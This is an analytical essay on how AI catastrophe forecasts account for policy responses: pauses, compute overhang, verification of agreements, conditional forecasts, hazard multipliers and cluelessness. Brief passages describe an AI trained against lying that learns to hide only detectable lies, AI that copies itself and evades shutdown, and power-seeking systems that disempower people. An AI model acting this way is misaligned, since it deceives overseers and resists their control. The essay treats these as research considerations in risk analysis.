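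At the assumed productivity, the research would take 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34. To finish within 30 months, research must be at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed, and below that level no policy can meet both promises.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the final system. Gan therefore tests a policy called *learn-then-replay*, in which developers devote all their computing power to safety research for a year and then resume development at its original pace. Because computing power quadruples during that year, the original pace requires only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. The rest still goes to safety.

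This policy keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at the assumed productivity, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the basic scenario. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

It would be hard to persuade people to accept a policy this cautious, because customers would get nothing until month 30 and it would cost 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, a cheaper version with 7.5 months of initial learning would cost about 4 percent of that value and leave an 8 percent risk.

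A ceiling without a deadline could last much longer than its supporters expect. It would delay development by 25 months if research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Across ten models of how safety research might work, the ceiling's effect ranges from lowering the probability of catastrophe by 74 percentage points to raising it by 24. A ceiling also requires assessors to measure a hazard that nobody yet knows how to measure.

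### Chips that accumulate during a pause

During a pause on building stronger AI, companies may keep buying chips. The unused computing power, called a *compute overhang*, could let them advance very quickly once the pause ends. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that society would have no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. The AI Futures Project compares the overhang to "dry tinder". It worries most about international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse.

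In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff can lower the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. In this scenario, developers then return half of their enlarged computing power to capability research. At first they advance twice as fast as they otherwise would, and at the end still 1.35 times as fast, so the takeoff finishes in month 23 instead of month 30. The pause adds 0.028 of state hazard, but the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201 by shortening the time spent with each later system.

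The overhang makes the pause safer in this model because step hazard depends only on how far capability rises, not on how fast. But the overhang argument is that a sudden advance is more dangerous than a gradual one. Step hazard in the scenario totals 0.693 and the pause reduces total hazard by 0.173, so the pause would increase risk if the haste afterwards raised step hazard by more than 25 percent. If the danger of each advance rose in proportion to its speed, step hazard would rise by at least 35 percent, which is enough to reverse the result.

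The usual reply to the overhang argument is that developers can use the spare chips for safety research or to serve customers. In the learn-then-replay policy, the growing supply of chips lets developers resume development and do more safety research at the same time. But this works only if they keep to the original pace after the pause and the research really is about safety. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research. It proposes making companies publish the results, so that they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research.

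A government could also limit the jump directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how much a developer may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as it learns from the technology's development and from waiting. The paper proves that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator does not know what the developer has learned or how strongly the developer wants to proceed. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The model assumes a single developer that cannot evade the cap, so it does not solve the problem of enforcement.

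### Agreements that become harder to keep

Growing computing power also makes it quicker to cheat on a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop advancing AI while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed on the first day. If it complied for a year first, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. The visible gap between the countries would not have changed, but the leader would have less time to respond.

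Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without an answer from the other, and 1.0 if both race. If q is the chance that the other country detects the cheating in time and resumes development too, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q, or q ≥ 0.32

As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep q at 0.32. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than the agreement is worth. In the example, each will pay for a detection rate of at most 0.056 a month.

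| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up by cheating | Monthly detection rate needed | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If the countries also commit to equal safety research, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

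The payoffs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts, but they suggest that an inspection standard can be adequate at first and later become too slow. If a country starts cheating after a year and inspectors take ten months to notice, the country will already have caught up. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of the periods in Gan's example. Also limiting the growth of computing power would preserve more time to respond and leave a smaller overhang if the agreement collapsed.

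## What AI risk forecasts assume about responses

Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe has to assume something about how governments and companies will respond to the danger. Few forecasters state this assumption, so two people can publish the same probability while expecting opposite responses.

### How published estimates treat responses

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied six probabilities, each of which takes the earlier premises as true.

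| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Such systems permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% |
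| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the premises to get a risk of about 5 percent, but raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. Carlsmith includes responses to AI risk in premises 3 to 5 rather than giving them a separate premise, and they can raise or lower the risk. Regulation, liability and public backlash make developers less willing to use a system that may be unsafe, while competition makes them more willing.

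Nobody can recover these judgments from the total. A forecaster who raised premise 3 to 50 percent because of racing, and lowered premise 5 to 32 percent because governments would contain failures better, would still arrive at 5 percent.

Carlsmith also describes a response that could do harm even if the developer had no rivals. If a developer catches an AI lying and penalises it for lies during training, the AI may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. The developer might then think it had solved the problem. Carlsmith gives no separate probability for this.

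In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. He said these figures already allow for people taking the risks more seriously. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected humanity to remove in time. Removing one of two bullets from six chambers lowers the chance from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6, which cuts the cumulative hazard by about 55 percent. The comparison covers all risks together, and Ord gave no figure for responses that add risk.

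In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-term questions. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The forecasters decided for themselves how to account for responses to AI risk. One lowered their estimate from 21 to 18 percent, partly after thinking about regulation, which they had hardly considered in the original estimate. Another went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because they thought growing public attention made a slowdown more likely.

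The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives four main reasons why sceptics and worried participants disagreed about the risk, and one is how well they expected society to respond. One sceptic expected people to react to harmful AI like an immune system. A worried participant replied that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. Better knowledge of AI would therefore not close the whole gap between the worried group's 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent, because part of it comes from different expectations about how people will respond.

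A more recent example, from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives separate figures for the risk with and without a response. In the example, strict American risk limits cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, which means the total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51. For the 40 percent figure, the project assumes that other countries don't regulate adequately and that the United States stays ahead of China.

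The Project does not say how much regulation directly reduces the risk or how much others' adjustments offset that reduction. Its figures do put an upper bound on the offset, because regulation cannot remove more hazard than there was to begin with. The direct effect is therefore at most 1.39, and since the net fall is 0.88, the offset ratio is at most 0.37. The Project also suggests relaxing the limits if China speeds up, which could leave the risk above 40 percent, but it gives no probability for that.

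*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's 2025 guest post for the Project, discusses harmful responses more openly. Marsh is unsure whether policies that strengthen the United States in a race raise or lower the risk. Such policies could push China to negotiate, or they could make an agreement less attractive to Washington. Marsh does not quantify either possibility.

Gan's 2026 models do the most to include responses, since the companies in them react to one another. But the models start from the Project's 75 percent, so they are not an independent forecast.

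### Why conditional forecasts mislead

One way to estimate the effect of a response is to ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is with the response and without it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability with the response and calculated the probability without it from each person's other answers. The table gives the medians.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
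|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 18% | 27.8% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| International pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.8% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| US law requiring tests before release | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Greater public concern | 25% | 20.5% | 0.13% | 0.12% |

Rosenberg and colleagues warn against reading the answers as estimates of an event's effects alone, because most participants also considered what the event would reveal about the world. The last row therefore doesn't necessarily show that public concern makes AI more dangerous, since people might become more concerned because AI had started doing alarming things. Similarly, Congress is more likely to pass a strict law after a frightening incident.

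A good policy can appear harmful in a forecast if it is more likely to be adopted when the danger is greater. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one more dangerous than the other. Regulation would halve the cumulative hazard in either world, but legislators are much more likely to pass it in the more dangerous one.

| | Safer world | More dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that regulation passes | 20% | 80% |
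| Catastrophe without regulation | 5% | 35% |
| Catastrophe with regulation | 2.5% | 19.4% |

Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, 500 in the safer world and 500 in the dangerous one. Regulation passes in 100 of the safer futures and 400 of the dangerous ones. About 80 of these 500 regulated futures end in catastrophe, or 16 percent. Of the 500 unregulated futures, 400 are safer and 100 are dangerous, and 55 end in catastrophe, or 11 percent. A forecaster who fully understood this would report a higher risk given regulation, even though regulation lowers the risk in each world.

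The opposite error is also possible. Suppose regulation raised the hazard by half in both worlds, but passed 80 percent of the time in the safer world and 20 percent in the dangerous one. The risk would be 15 percent with regulation and 29 percent without it, so a harmful law would seem to cut the risk by about half. This could happen if competent governments both passed more laws and handled AI better in other ways.

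All 11 members of the worried group said they would be less worried if regulation passed. Their lower estimates given regulation are weak evidence that regulation works, because they may have been picturing a world with more capable governments.

### What to ask instead

A forecaster should ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the law passed. The coin is equally likely to land heads in either world, so the result says nothing about how dangerous AI is. In the example, the two ways of asking about regulation give:

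Regulation passes as usual: 0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 19.4% = 16%

A coin toss imposes it: 0.5 × 2.5% + 0.5 × 19.4% = 11%

If the coin toss rules out regulation, the risk is the average of 5 and 35 percent, or 20 percent. Regulation therefore lowers the risk from 20 to 11 percent.

A forecasting question about a decision should hold fixed everything that came before the decision, such as the abilities of existing models, but nothing that comes after it. Asking about the effect of a law with "all else equal" could lead a forecaster to estimate only the direct effect and ignore rivals who speed up and companies that move abroad.

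Another approach is to specify the evidence of danger in the question. Forecasters could assume that testers have found an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down, then estimate the risk with and without regulation. This removes much of the difference between worlds where regulation passes and worlds where it does not. The 2023 study did not include questions about combinations of events, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists how to ask them among its open questions.

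### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect whether the event it predicts happens. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour that a sound bank is failing can make the bank fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money. He called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. A *self-defeating* forecast prompts people to prevent what it predicts. One sceptic in the 2023 study gave a low estimate partly because AI safety researchers gave high ones, and thought the researchers might be reacting to complacency like the sceptic's own.

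Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 40 percent if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast f leads to precautions that remove half a point. Then

actual risk = 0.40 − 0.5f

Suppose warnings reduce AI risk to 0.40 − 0.5f, where f is the published forecast. Publishing 40 percent would cut the risk to 20 percent, and the only accurate forecast would be 26.7 percent. If warnings instead make rivals race, the risk might be 0.10 + 0.5f. Publishing 10 percent would then raise it to 15 percent, and the accurate forecast would be 20 percent.

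In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. A sudden change in reactions can make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose a government would ban development at any forecast of 30 percent or more, and the ban would cut the risk from 35 to 10 percent. A forecast of 35 percent would be too high because it would trigger the ban, and a forecast of 10 percent would be too low because it wouldn't.

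Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name *performative prediction*. In a 2020 paper of that title, Juan Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a lender that charges a borrower more because it predicts a default, and the higher charge makes default more likely. They prove that a model repeatedly retrained on the results of its own predictions will settle if people react weakly enough to those predictions. In the first example above, a forecaster who kept correcting the last forecast would publish 40, 20, 30 and 25 percent, and eventually settle near 26.7. If each point of forecast risk removed more than one point of actual risk, the corrections would get larger each time.

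In that example, publishing a forecast of 40 percent leaves less risk than publishing the accurate 26.7 percent, which gives a forecaster a reason to exaggerate. But readers who suspect exaggeration will discount the forecast, and exaggeration does harm if the main reaction is to race to build AI.

It is also hard to tell a self-defeating forecast from a wrong one. A sceptic in the 2023 study cited the Y2K computer bug as a false alarm. Companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before 2000, so the fact that little went wrong does not prove that the warnings were wrong. Countries that made few repairs also had few failures, which is better evidence for the sceptic's view.

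### What AI warnings have done

Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates in the 2023 study cited policy responses. During the study, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By November, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The warnings probably contributed to these policy responses, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed many people by themselves.

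Developers have responded less cautiously. An open letter in March 2023 asked them to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and no leading company did. Elon Musk signed it and announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

The clearest evidence that a warning can speed up development comes from the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May, he emailed Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023, Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years, had helped Google's DeepMind get early funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's 2015 email shows that fear of AI could be a reason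 to build it, though his account doesn't show how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI and DeepMind.

Governments can draw the same conclusion. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which a race with China can end in human extinction. When asked whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not also pause.

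## Putting a response of uncertain sign into a forecast

A forecaster who thinks a new law will probably make AI safer, but might make it more dangerous, could multiply the hazard by a single average figure such as 0.825. The same figure can describe a law that is certain to cut the hazard by 17.5 percent or one that will probably halve it but has a 10 percent chance of multiplying it by 2.5. The average doesn't show how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, or whether it would occur in a world that was fairly safe or already in serious danger. That last difference can decide whether the law is worth passing.

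### The hazard multiplier

The *hazard multiplier*, m, is the cumulative hazard with a response divided by the cumulative hazard without it. A response with an m of 0.5 halves the hazard, and one with an m above 1 increases it. For example, if a rule lowers the cumulative hazard from 0.20 to 0.17, m is 0.85.

Let P₀ be the probability of catastrophe without the response. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 1 − P₀, or e^(−H). Multiplying H by m raises that chance to the power m, so the risk with the response is

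P = 1 − (1 − P₀)^m

The response may also never happen. If q is the chance that it does, then

overall risk = (1 − q) × P₀ + q × (average risk with the response)

### A law that probably helps

Suppose the risk without a law is 20 percent, and the forecaster sees three possible results if the law passes.

| Result of the law | Probability | m | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps | 65% | 0.5 | 10.6% |
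| It makes no difference | 25% | 1 | 20.0% |
| It backfires | 10% | 2.5 | 42.8% |

The average risk with the law is

0.65 × 10.56% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.10 × 42.76% = 16.1%

The law therefore lowers the expected risk by almost four percentage points, even though it has a one in ten chance of more than doubling the risk. If the law has a 60 percent chance of passing, the overall forecast is 17.7 percent. Using the average multiplier of 0.825 would have put the risk with the law at 16.8 percent instead of 16.1, because extra hazard adds less to the probability when the hazard is already high.

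The forecaster can also ask how likely backfire would have to be to cancel the benefit. The law saves 9.4 points when it helps and costs 22.8 points when it backfires. If the chance of no difference stays at 25 percent and the chance of backfire is b, the two effects cancel when

b × 22.8 = (0.75 − b) × 9.4

which gives a b of about 22 percent. The forecaster may be unsure whether the true chance of backfire is 5 or 15 percent, but both are below the break-even point, so the law lowers the expected risk either way.

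The break-even point depends on the baseline, and published baselines differ widely. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of 25 percent, which is a third of the AI Futures Project's figure. The table applies the same law to three baselines.

| Risk without the law | If it helps | If it backfires | Average with the law | Break-even chance of backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
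| 5% | 2.5% | 12.0% | 4.1% | 19% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 42.8% | 16.1% | 22% |
| 75% | 50.0% | 96.9% | 60.9% | 40% |

Someone who thinks catastrophe is already likely should accept a larger chance that a response will backfire, because there is less left to lose. So two people who agree completely about a law's effects can still disagree about whether to pass it.

### When backfire strikes the more dangerous world

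The forecaster has so far treated the baseline as a single number. Suppose instead that the risk is equally likely to be 5 percent or 35 percent, which still averages 20 percent. A law either halves the hazard or, with an overall probability of 20 percent, backfires and multiplies it by 2.5.

| Where the law can backfire | Risk in the safer world | Risk in the more dangerous world | Average risk |
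|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 5.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Only in the safer world, with a 40% chance | 6.3% | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| In both worlds, with a 20% chance in each | 4.4% | 28.7% | 16.6% |
| Only in the more dangerous world, with a 40% chance | 2.5% | 38.0% | 20.3% |

All three cases with a law have the same average multiplier, 0.9, and the same overall chance of backfire. Yet the law removes more than a third of the risk in one case and slightly raises it in another, because multiplying a large hazard by 2.5 adds far more risk than multiplying a small one by the same amount.

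There are reasons to expect responses to backfire more often when the baseline risk is already high. If AI could soon give its owner a decisive military advantage, the world is more dangerous, and a state that sees its rival slow down has more reason to rush ahead. A rival that cuts corners also raises the baseline risk and increases the harm done when work moves to it.

But danger can also make a response less likely to backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that know a disaster would ruin them both are more willing to slow down together. The forecaster therefore has to specify the source of the danger. A slowdown may be safest where the danger is greatest if the main threat is AI that nobody can control and governments know it, but it may do the most harm there if the main threat is a desperate race.

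Danger may also affect whether the law passes, so conditional forecasts can mislead. If the law has a 20 percent chance of passing in the safer world and an 80 percent chance in the dangerous one, the overall forecast is 17.4 percent when backfire is equally likely in both worlds and 21.0 percent when it happens only in the dangerous one. The forecaster needs a separate q and a separate chance of backfire for each world.

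### Building the multiplier from its parts

A forecaster who guesses m directly may forget one of the ways a response can add risk. It is safer to estimate each part as a share of the baseline hazard and add them up:

m = 1 − reduction + delay + racing + acceleration + substitution

The reduction minus the delay is the direct effect, and the other three terms make up the offset. The racing term can be negative, since rivals may slow down too.

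Gan's scenario of a one-year pause gives values for two of the terms. Safety research during the pause lowers the remaining cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, a reduction equal to 0.64 of the baseline. Waiting adds 0.018, or 0.01 of the baseline. The multiplier m is therefore 0.37 before any rival reacts. Gan represents the rival only as a limit on how long the delay may last, so a forecaster who uses this multiplier still has to add terms for racing and substitution.

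The table fills in all five terms for a hypothetical national law that slows the largest developers. The numbers are illustrative judgments informed by the evidence in the last column.

| Share of baseline hazard | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable | What can set the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Gan's scenario at the favourable end, otherwise judgment |
| Delay | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Calculations from a takeoff scenario |
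| Racing | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Game theory and a few historical cases |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | Studies of trucks, forests and guns |
| Substitution | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Share of work that moves × its relative danger × reduction |
| **Multiplier m** | **0.33** | **0.90** | **1.60** | |
| **Risk, from a 20% baseline** | **7.1%** | **18.2%** | **30.0%** | |

The evidence constrains some terms much better than others. A rush before a deadline happens once and involves only models that are nearly ready, so a forecaster can set an upper bound on the acceleration term by counting them. The delay term follows from the length of the pause and the danger of the systems that exist during it. The substitution offset, 0.1 to 1.5 times the reduction, rests on guesses, but about things researchers could observe, such as where developers train their models.

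Racing is the hardest term to estimate, because even its sign is uncertain and no one has measured it for AI. Racing and the reduction together account for about two-thirds of the gap between the favourable and unfavourable columns.

Even the multiplier in the unfavourable column is well below the 2.5 in the earlier examples. To reach 2.5, racing would have to add 1.2 times the baseline hazard, which could happen if the law removed restraint that would otherwise have lasted. In Gan's model of three companies, moving from a common rule with at most 12 months' delay to an open race roughly doubles the hazard. But if everyone is already racing at full speed, there is little restraint left for a law to remove. A forecaster who gives a multiplier of 2.5 a 10 percent chance should be able to describe the agreement or habit of caution that the law would break.

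### Shared causes and double counting

Adding up the worst value of every term exaggerates the risk if the terms are independent, since they are unlikely to all take their worst values at once. The exaggeration may be small if the terms share a cause. For example, a capable and hostile rival is likely both to race and to take up displaced work.

Suppose a law removes 0.40 of the baseline hazard, while racing and substitution each have a 20 percent chance of adding 0.30 and otherwise add nothing. If only one of them adds hazard, m is 0.9 and the law still helps. If both do, m is 1.2 and the law backfires. The chance of backfire is 4 percent if the two are independent, and 20 percent if the same rival causes both.

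The average multiplier is 0.72 in both cases, and the average risk is nearly the same, at 14.8 and 14.7 percent. A common cause like this mostly affects the chance of doing harm. The average changes much more when the cause of backfire also contributes to the baseline danger, as in the example with two worlds.

Applying a multiplier to a baseline that already allows for a response can count that response twice. Toby Ord's and Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, for example, already allow for some response to the danger. In the first example above, the overall forecast of 17.7 percent already includes a 60 percent chance that the law passes. A forecaster who mistook it for the risk without a law and applied the three multipliers again would put the risk with the law at 14.3 percent instead of 16.1.

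The terms can also overlap. If a foreign company speeds up because it hires researchers who left American firms, the added danger could count as racing or as substitution, but should be counted only once. One solution is to list the extra work the law would cause and assign each piece to one term. A model released early escapes the rule and may also be more dangerous because it was rushed. If the forecaster has already lowered the reduction to allow for models that escape, the acceleration term should include only the extra danger from haste.

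### When the odds themselves are unclear

All of these calculations need a probability of backfire, and the evidence may not provide one. Philosophers call a severe form of this problem *cluelessness*. Greaves's *Cluelessness* separates simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, helping an old lady across the road might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to the birth of a dictator. But an exactly parallel chain could follow from not helping her, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

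In a complex case, we have specific reasons to expect good indirect effects and other specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

Slowing AI development could also either reduce or increase the risk. The argument that rivals would relax rests on different evidence from the argument that they would seize the lead.

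Suppose the forecaster in the first example can say only that the chance of backfire is between 5 and 35 percent, a range that includes the break-even point of 22 percent. The chance of no difference is still 25 percent. Four ways of handling this uncertainty lead to different reports.

| Treatment | Reported risk with the law | Compared with 20% without it |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution, with even weight across the range | 19.4% | Slightly lower |
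| Separate scenarios | 10.6%, 20.0% or 42.8% | Depends on the scenario |
| A range of probabilities | 14.5% to 24.2% | Unclear |
| Law's effect set to zero | 20.0% | The same |

### One probability distribution

The forecaster can put weights on the possible chances of backfire and average them. This always produces an answer, and it lets the forecaster combine the response with the rest of the forecast. Greaves accepts that this approach may be right. On this view, a rational person settles on some probability and then calculates as usual. Governments decide whether to go to war or raise taxes under similar uncertainty, and Greaves notes that most people do not find everyday choices of this kind paralysing.

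Precise numbers also have a good record in forecasting. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to match common verbal expressions, including ones recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made them less accurate. But the researchers could score those forecasts because they knew whether each event had happened. There are not many AI catastrophes to score forecasters on, so skill at separating a 10 percent risk from a 15 percent one may not carry over to forecasting them.

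Critics object that giving a single number implies knowledge nobody has. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, calls it naive to think that ordinary expected-value reasoning solves the problem, because the evidence often doesn't support any particular probability. Weighting the possible probabilities doesn't answer the objection, since the weights are just as arbitrary. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, offers an account of cluelessness that is easier to reconcile with a single estimate, in which a forecaster may have a best guess but expect that further thought or evidence could change it a lot. That is a reason to report the guess along with how fragile it is, rather than withhold it.

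### Separate scenarios

The forecaster can instead describe what happens if the law helps, does nothing or backfires, without saying how likely each is. This directs attention to preparation. Girven describes exercises, run 52 times in all, in which policymakers and researchers played through crises caused by advanced AI. The aim was to find out which decisions and plans they would need, not to predict what would happen. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

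Another method, robust decision making, uses a computer to run thousands of scenarios and find policies that do tolerably well in most of them. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* argues for this approach, which its author had not yet seen applied to AI.

If a forecast lists scenarios without probabilities, readers will supply their own. Three scenarios printed side by side look equally likely, even if the forecaster thinks one is six times as likely as another. Choosing the option with the best worst case avoids probabilities, but the answer then depends on which scenarios are on the list. In the example, anyone following that rule would reject the law because 42.8 percent is worse than 20, even if the chance of backfire were one in a million.

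Worst-case reasoning works better when someone can design the policy for the worst case, as Koh and Sanguanmoo do with their adaptive speed limit. But their model leaves out rivals, the main reason a slowdown could backfire.

### Ranges of probabilities

A forecaster who can't defend any single probability can keep the whole range from 5 to 35 percent, which gives a range of risks from 14.5 to 24.2 percent. Under what Mogensen calls the *maximality rule*, one option is better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. Neither passing the law nor rejecting it meets that test, so both are permissible.

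*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical version of the malaria example. Saving a child is worth 10 units, and granting a sick child's wish is worth 1. But the chance that future generations run out of resources is 30 percent if the donor grants the wish and anywhere from 30 to 80 percent if the donor saves the child. Running out is worth −100 units, and avoiding it is worth 50. Granting the wish therefore has an expected value of 6, while saving the child has one anywhere between −60 and 15, so the uncertain effect can outweigh the larger direct benefit of saving the child.

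Using a range for the chance of backfire acknowledges ignorance, but it can permit too many options. Suppose a weaker law would carry a risk of 19 percent at the low end of the range and 21.5 percent at the high end. The weaker law is never the best choice, because the full law is better when the chance of backfire is below 22 percent and having no law is better when it is above. The maximality rule still permits the weaker law, because neither alternative is better across the whole range. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that Elliott Thornley won a 2026 essay competition on cluelessness with an argument that choosers can rule out options like this one.

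The rule is also sensitive to the exact ends of the range. If the range ran from 5 to 21 percent, the law would be clearly better, but raising the upper end to 23 percent makes the comparison indeterminate. Magnus Vinding, another prizewinner, proposed degrees of preference instead. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the range of 5 to 35 percent, the law's midpoint is 19.4 percent and its half-width is 4.8 points, against exactly 20 percent with no law. The score is about 0.13, a slight preference for the law. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that this would help much in practice, because nobody knows exactly where such a range should end.

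Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that someone whose starting range includes every probability from 0 to 1 cannot, in some cases, learn from experience. However much evidence arrives, some starting probabilities in the range are so extreme that the evidence barely changes them. A forecaster who uses ranges should therefore exclude values that the evidence makes implausible, such as a 95 percent chance that a modest reporting rule backfires.

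### Setting the effect to zero

Some forecasters leave out effects they can't estimate. If they set only the offset to zero, they give the law full credit for its direct effect, which is a judgment in its favour. If they set the law's whole effect to zero, m equals 1 and the law gets no credit. Forecasters who write only that they "ignored uncertain effects" leave readers unable to tell which they did.

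Complete uncertainty about the sign does not justify an m of 1 either. If the hazard is equally likely to halve or double, the average risk rises from 20 to 23.3 percent, because doubling adds more risk than halving removes. Assuming zero net effect is reasonable where the possible effects are symmetrical, as in Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road. Greaves argues that this reasoning does not apply in complex cases, where the competing reasons are different in kind.

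Kollin and colleagues defend a related idea, *bracketing*, as a way to make decisions. The decision-maker sets aside the people for whom it is unclear which option is better and chooses based on the effects on everyone else. In the malaria example, that means setting aside future generations and saving the child. Bracketing does not mean assuming that the effect on future generations is zero.

Bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and one version can reject an option that is better in every possible state of the world. It also cannot produce a forecast, since the probability of catastrophe has to include all the effects. A legislator could still use it to justify an AI law with a clear benefit to people today. But if the law's main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, bracketing the uncertain effects may remove the reason for passing it.

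A single probability distribution is the most useful starting point for forecasting total risk, because the other treatments either give no overall probability or assume zero effect without stating that this is a judgment. The forecaster should include the range of inputs they consider defensible and warn readers if the sign changes within that range. Scenarios can then show what to prepare for. This practical compromise does not settle the philosophical dispute. The judges of the 2026 competition, who included Mogensen and Clifton, saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds.

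### Reporting the result

The report should give the parts of the forecast as well as the total. For the first example, it could read:

> Without the law, we put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. If it passes, our average estimate is 16 percent. We think there is a 65 percent chance that it lowers the risk to 11 percent, a 25 percent chance that it makes no difference, and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk to 43 percent. On this measure, the law would not be worthwhile if the chance of backfire were above 22 percent. We assume that backfire is no more likely in a more dangerous world, and the benefit could disappear if that assumption is wrong.

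Phrases such as "a serious possibility of backfire" can accompany these numbers but should not replace them. Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numerical estimates to verbal descriptions of uncertainty in foreign policy, and the same advice applies here.

The report should also say how much evidence supports the chance of backfire. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends asking experts not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever is left after counting the evidence on both sides is ignorance. The evidence for an outcome gives its *belief*, and belief plus ignorance gives its *plausibility*.

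Two experts can both put the chance of backfire at 10 percent but differ widely in how much they leave unknown. One might have evidence of 0.10 for backfire and 0.90 against, with nothing unknown. The other might have 0.05 for and 0.45 against, with 0.50 unknown. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against, which gives 10 percent in both cases. But the plausibility of backfire, which is the evidence for it plus the unknown share, is 10 percent for the first expert and 55 percent for the second, far above the break-even point.

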